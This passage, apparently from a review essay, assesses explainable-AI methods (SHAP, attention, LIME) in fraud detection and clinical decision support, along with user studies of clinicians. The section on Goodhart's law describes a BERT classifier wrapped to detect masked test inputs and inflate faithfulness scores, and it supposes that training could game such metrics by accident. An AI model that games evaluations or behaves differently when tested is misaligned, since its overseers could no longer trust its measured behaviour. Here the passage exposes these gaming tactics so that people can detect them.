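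Uddin trained the models on the earliest 60% of transactions, tuned the combination on the next 20% and tested it once on the last 20%. An earlier evaluation had split the transactions at random, which can put transactions from the same card and period in both the training and test sets. Uddin has withdrawn SGAE's results from that evaluation.

In the time-ordered test, SGAE had a PR-AUC of 0.5045, compared with 0.5025 for XGBoost alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0027 to 0.0074, so the test does not show that SGAE was better. SGAE also did no better than giving the LSTM a constant weight of 0.15, which requires no SHAP scores. Repeating the evaluation over three time windows led to the same conclusion.

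Uddin's study found no case in which the method helped. This is strong evidence against a large benefit on these data, because the test included simpler ways of combining the same two models. However, the result mostly concerns familiar cards, since 97.9% of the test transactions came from cards in the training data.

The quality of the SHAP scores may be part of the problem. In the earlier version of the work, *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) explained one LSTM with both DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP on 200 transactions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.49. A correlation of 0.49 typically means that the two methods put about two in three pairs of features in the same order, where chance would give one in two. Uddin and Aziz take it to mean that the methods agree on about half of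 the ranking, but a correlation does not measure the share of matching ranks.

If KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP used the same reference data, at least one of them was inaccurate, as with GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP on DistilBERT. KernelSHAP's sampling error could be large with more than 400 features, and DeepSHAP may have handled the LSTM's layers poorly. Either problem can make SHAP scores from an LSTM and from XGBoost disagree, even if the two models rely on the same features. SGAE would treat that disagreement as information about the transaction.

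The revised study uses a different estimator for the LSTM, a version of GradientSHAP with 256 samples per transaction. Uddin checked that the scores added up to nearly the right total, but this does not show that the individual scores are correct. In the earlier version, Uddin and Aziz found that XGBoost's feature rankings were far more consistent than the LSTM's across random subsamples of the test data. In the revised study, the LSTM's scores were the most consistent when Uddin retrained the models. A bank that documents how stable its explanations are therefore needs to state what varied between runs.

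### When an explanation measure becomes a target

Once developers train a model to score well on an explanation measure, a good score is weaker evidence that the model's explanations are good. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A score may reflect explanation quality in the systems researchers first tested it on, but stop doing so as developers build new systems to raise it.

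In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) put a BERT classifier inside a program that detects whether a text is complete or has had words removed for a test. The program passes complete texts to the classifier. Otherwise, it sets the confidence in the original label to zero if the important words are missing and to one if only those words remain.

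These are the comprehensiveness scores on film reviews, where each explanation consisted of the top 10% of words:

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the added program |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The F1 score stayed at 92.4% throughout, and the explanations of complete reviews did not change. Yet randomly chosen words now scored higher than LIME had on the original classifier, so anyone who compared only these scores would conclude that random words gave a better explanation than LIME.

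Hsia and colleagues did this deliberately, but training could produce a milder form by accident. If the loss rewards comprehensiveness, a network can learn to lose confidence whenever a mask token replaces a keyword, without changing its predictions for complete texts. A random ranking would help reveal this, because its score would rise too.

Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, and a test passes 80% of the faithful ones and 20% of the others. An explanation that passes then has an 80% chance of being faithful. If developers train their models on the test and the pass rates rise to 95% and 80%, that chance falls to 54%, only slightly above the 50% chance for an untested explanation.

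This weakens some of the evidence for explanation-guided training more than the rest. Saadallah trained the model to lower entropy and reports that entropy fell, which shows that the training worked but not that the explanations are more faithful. The researchers who combined word scores did not train directly on comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so their improvement on those measures is more informative. SHAPformer and ViT Shapley learn from masked inputs, but their training rewards accurate predictions or accurate Shapley estimates, not a high score on a deletion test.

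A developer can guard against the problem by keeping at least one test out of training and model selection. For example, the developer of the hospital model that relied on patients' ID numbers could add a penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the ID number. The network could then learn an output that is flat around each training patient's number but changes between those numbers. The gradient would be close to zero for every training patient, even though the prediction still depended on the ID number. A held-out test that swaps ID numbers between patients and compares the predictions would expose the dependence.

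## What people do with the explanations

A faithful explanation helps a nurse only if the nurse makes better decisions with it. User studies measure several outcomes that papers often treat as one: whether people like an explanation, whether they say they trust the model, how often they follow its advice, and how often they decide correctly. Many papers measure none of these, and Eshkiki and colleagues found that only 44% of the 43 biomedical papers they analysed proposed any validation with people.

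An explanation can increase a user's trust in a model and agreement with it while reducing the number of correct decisions. Suppose a sepsis network raises 90 alarms, 30 true and 60 false. A nurse who cannot tell them apart acts on 60% of each kind, and so makes 42 correct decisions by acting on 18 true alarms and dismissing 24 false ones. If the nurse acts on 90% of each kind after seeing a convincing chart, correct decisions fall to 33. Agreement with the model has risen by half, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust too. The chart has not helped the nurse recognise false alarms, though a hospital might still accept this result because missing sepsis is worse than checking a healthy patient.

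### What people say about explanations

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. For each outcome, the table covers only the studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Share reporting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, as clinicians rated it | 22 | 91% |
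| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Safety when the model may be wrong | 6 | 33% |

Most of these 51 studies were small, with ten or fewer clinicians taking part in 33 of them. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 as having a high risk of bias.

Favourable ratings are weak evidence that an explanation influences decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful clinicians rated an explanation and how much it influenced them. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts. One clinician said the top-ranked blood marker "matches what I would have guessed at first glance", while another admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."

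Testing whether people understand an explanation is a better check than asking them to rate it. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) describes such a test with 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians. But a nurse can read a SHAP chart correctly and still act on a false alarm.

Technical training does not stop people from over-trusting explanations. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined how data scientists use the SHAP software and a tool for generalised additive models. The researchers interviewed 6 data scientists, watched 11 use the tools to look for common faults, and surveyed 197. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to over-trust both tools. Generalised additive models are simple enough for the second tool to plot exactly what they compute, so unfaithful explanations cannot be the only cause.

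### Separating the explanation from the prediction

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see only a prediction with people who see the same prediction and an explanation. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes 20 physicians who each assessed ten lung cancer patients, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP charts. Their accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%, but all of that gain could have come from the predictions.

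In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without image-based explanations, and asked them what had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. The table compares their results for the normal model with those of two smaller studies, one of neurosurgeons (figures from Ud Din and colleagues' review) and one of dermatologists (figures from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*).

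| Participants | Unaided | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Explanations added between 0.8 and 2.8 percentage points to accuracy. The dermatologists' gain was statistically significant but small, at 0.29 standard deviations, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. The neurosurgeons' gain was not statistically significant. For the hospital clinicians, the 1.5-point difference was smaller than the margin of error of either group's improvement.

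The neurosurgery study also shows why the review's 68% for diagnostic decisions is too favourable. Ud Din and colleagues count the study as a positive result because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came from the prediction alone.

An earlier melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that AI predictions alone raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations made no further significant difference to accuracy, but it significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses.

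Explanations do not always make advice more persuasive either. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* describes 32 physicians who estimated the survival chances of 59 patients each, saw a model's estimate, and could then revise their own. The study measured influence by

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

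The median weight given to the model's estimate was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. At these weights, a physician who first estimated 60% and then saw a model estimate of 80% would settle on 67% without an explanation and 66% with one. In the one real-time hospital deployment in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

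### When the model is wrong

Explanations are supposed to be most valuable when the model makes a mistake. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by including three cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points from the unaided level when they saw the biased predictions alone, and by 9.1 points when they also saw explanations. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.2-point difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have prevented more than half of the drop or none of it.

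The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who recognized that this information was irrelevant could have dismissed the prediction. An explanation can therefore expose a fault in the model and still fail to protect the patient. The trial did not test attention maps or SHAP charts for tables of measurements, so the size of the effect may differ for those.

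Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of comparisons but followed 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. The study appears to be *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which had only ten participants, so the 86% is imprecise. It is also unclear from this figure how often the same clinicians would have followed those predictions without explanations. In a separate study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy and did not change trust. The two studies with positive safety results both used displays designed to make clinicians think more carefully, and one did this by presenting contrasting explanations.

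Some explanations may help people judge whether their own answers are right. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 dermatology trial that compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by similar images, heatmaps or text from a language model. Digital Health Insights reports that the text did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but their confidence better matched whether they were right. This is useful if unsure physicians then order another test or ask a colleague.

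### Adding a written account to SHAP

A written explanation could help people who do not know what a SHAP value is. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but they used the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers, so their results only suggest what people might do. In the first of five experiments, the language models judged the error in a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use by choosing one of four ranges.

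| Information shown | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and its inputs | 36% | 3.33 |
| The same, with SHAP scores | 38% | 3.41 |
| The same, with SHAP scores and error statistics | 42% | 3.81 |
| All of these and a written account | 39% | 3.92 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Always choosing the most common range, an error of 5% to 15%, would have been right 48% of the time, more often than participants were in any of the four conditions. SHAP scores show how the inputs led to a forecast but don't measure its error, so they were unlikely to help with this task.

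Most of the rise in confidence in this experiment came before Lukassen and colleagues added the written account, and the effect of the account itself was not significant. But in a second experiment, text raised confidence regardless of its content. In another, the written accounts made the language models less likely to flag unreliable forecasts based on abnormal inputs. A hospital that wants to add text to its sepsis alerts should therefore test that text on false alarms with its own nurses.

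### Comparing explanations with expert judgment

Doctors may trust a prediction more if the model seems to base it on the evidence they would use. Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, asked whether such predictions are more often right. They trained a Transformer on MRI scans and 18 clinical variables to predict whether rectal cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. They then combined its attention weights with gradients to make explanation maps.

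Three experienced physicians scored the attention maps without knowing the outcomes. In 100 test patients, attention fell mainly on the lymph node area in 18% of scans and mainly elsewhere in 38%. The physicians also ranked the 18 variables by relevance, and the correlation between their ranking and the attention ranking averaged 0.11 (standard deviation 0.25). Unrelated rankings of 18 items would average zero (standard deviation 0.24), so the match was barely better than chance.

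The physicians' agreement with the explanations had almost no correlation with whether the predictions were correct (0.03 for the scans and −0.03 for the clinical variables). A much simpler uncertainty score worked better. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated it by running the network 100 times on shifted or mirrored versions of each scan and measuring how much the output varied. The score had a correlation of −0.30 with correctness, and adding the physicians' agreement scores weakened this slightly to −0.28.

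The study had 100 patients, so it could have missed a weak relationship. The network was also poor. Its accuracy was 60%, and always predicting "no spread" would have achieved 57%. Agreement with experts might be more informative for a better network. But the result gives doctors no reason to trust a prediction more when its attention map looks right.

In *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026), Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle report much closer agreement with experts. They compared radiologists' markings on chest X-rays and mammograms with attention rollout from a Vision Transformer and with a deletion-based map from a convolutional network. Agreement was 95% and 97% for the Transformer, and 88% and 95% for the convolutional network.

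These percentages are high largely because the measure counts every pixel where the map and the markings match, including pixels that both leave blank. If a lesion and a highlighted area each cover 5% of an image and do not overlap, the agreement is still 90%. On a healthy X-ray with no markings, a blank map scores 100%. The published accuracy figures imply that about two thirds of the chest X-rays in the test set were healthy. The two networks also differed in their training and explainers, so the Transformer's lead is not evidence that attention itself matches radiologists better.

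Even a perfect match between a heatmap and an expert's outline would show only that the explanation is plausible, as with the lesion outlines in the breast ultrasound study. *EnsembleSkinNet* reports that heatmaps overlapped closely with dermatologists' outlines in 93.6% of samples, and treats this as evidence that the model's visual reasoning matches an expert's. The overlap doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the highlighted region or what the network inferred from it.

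In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the explanation that revealed the bias highlighted bone density, so it would have scored badly against a radiologist's markings.

### Attention and SHAP or LIME on the same screen

Only two of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review used attention maps, and neither also used SHAP or LIME. No known trial in any other field compares showing both kinds of explanation together with showing either alone, although one may exist. The claim that showing them side by side helps users therefore appears to be untested.

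A suitable trial would randomise nurses to see the prediction alone, the prediction with attention, the prediction with SHAP, or all three. It could use the two-step procedure from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which participants make a decision, see the model's suggestion and then decide again. The cases should include false alarms on which the attention and SHAP charts agree, because a nurse may find matching charts very convincing even though they are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

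### What a display should state

Clinicians have fairly consistent wishes about layout. According to the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, they want related features grouped and ordered by their contribution, with the patient's own results alongside. They prefer whole-number percentages and find decimals and negative values confusing. The physicians whom Tomasson and Westerkull (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, interviewed also wanted explanations to be concise. That leaves room for only a few warnings, and the most important ones follow from how the methods work:

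- The method and what it measures. A SHAP chart shows how features moved the output away from a reference value. An attention chart shows how the network weighted its inputs, and needs a note that a high weight may accompany evidence for or against the prediction.
- The reference input. A SHAP score for lactate means little unless the nurse knows whether the comparison is with an average patient, a survivor or a value of zero. LIME also needs a note on how it altered the record.
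- The variation between runs. The chart should show a range for each score and avoid ranking features whose ranges largely overlap. For attention, the developer should also report how much the map changes after retraining.
- A statement that the scores are not causes. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* likewise warns that attention weights do not always correspond to causal diagnostic reasoning.

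For the nurse with the sepsis alert, the caption could read: "Estimated risk 40%, compared with 10% for the average patient in this unit. Lactate raised the estimate by 12 points (SHAP, range 10 to 14 over ten runs). These scores describe the model's calculation, not the cause of the illness."
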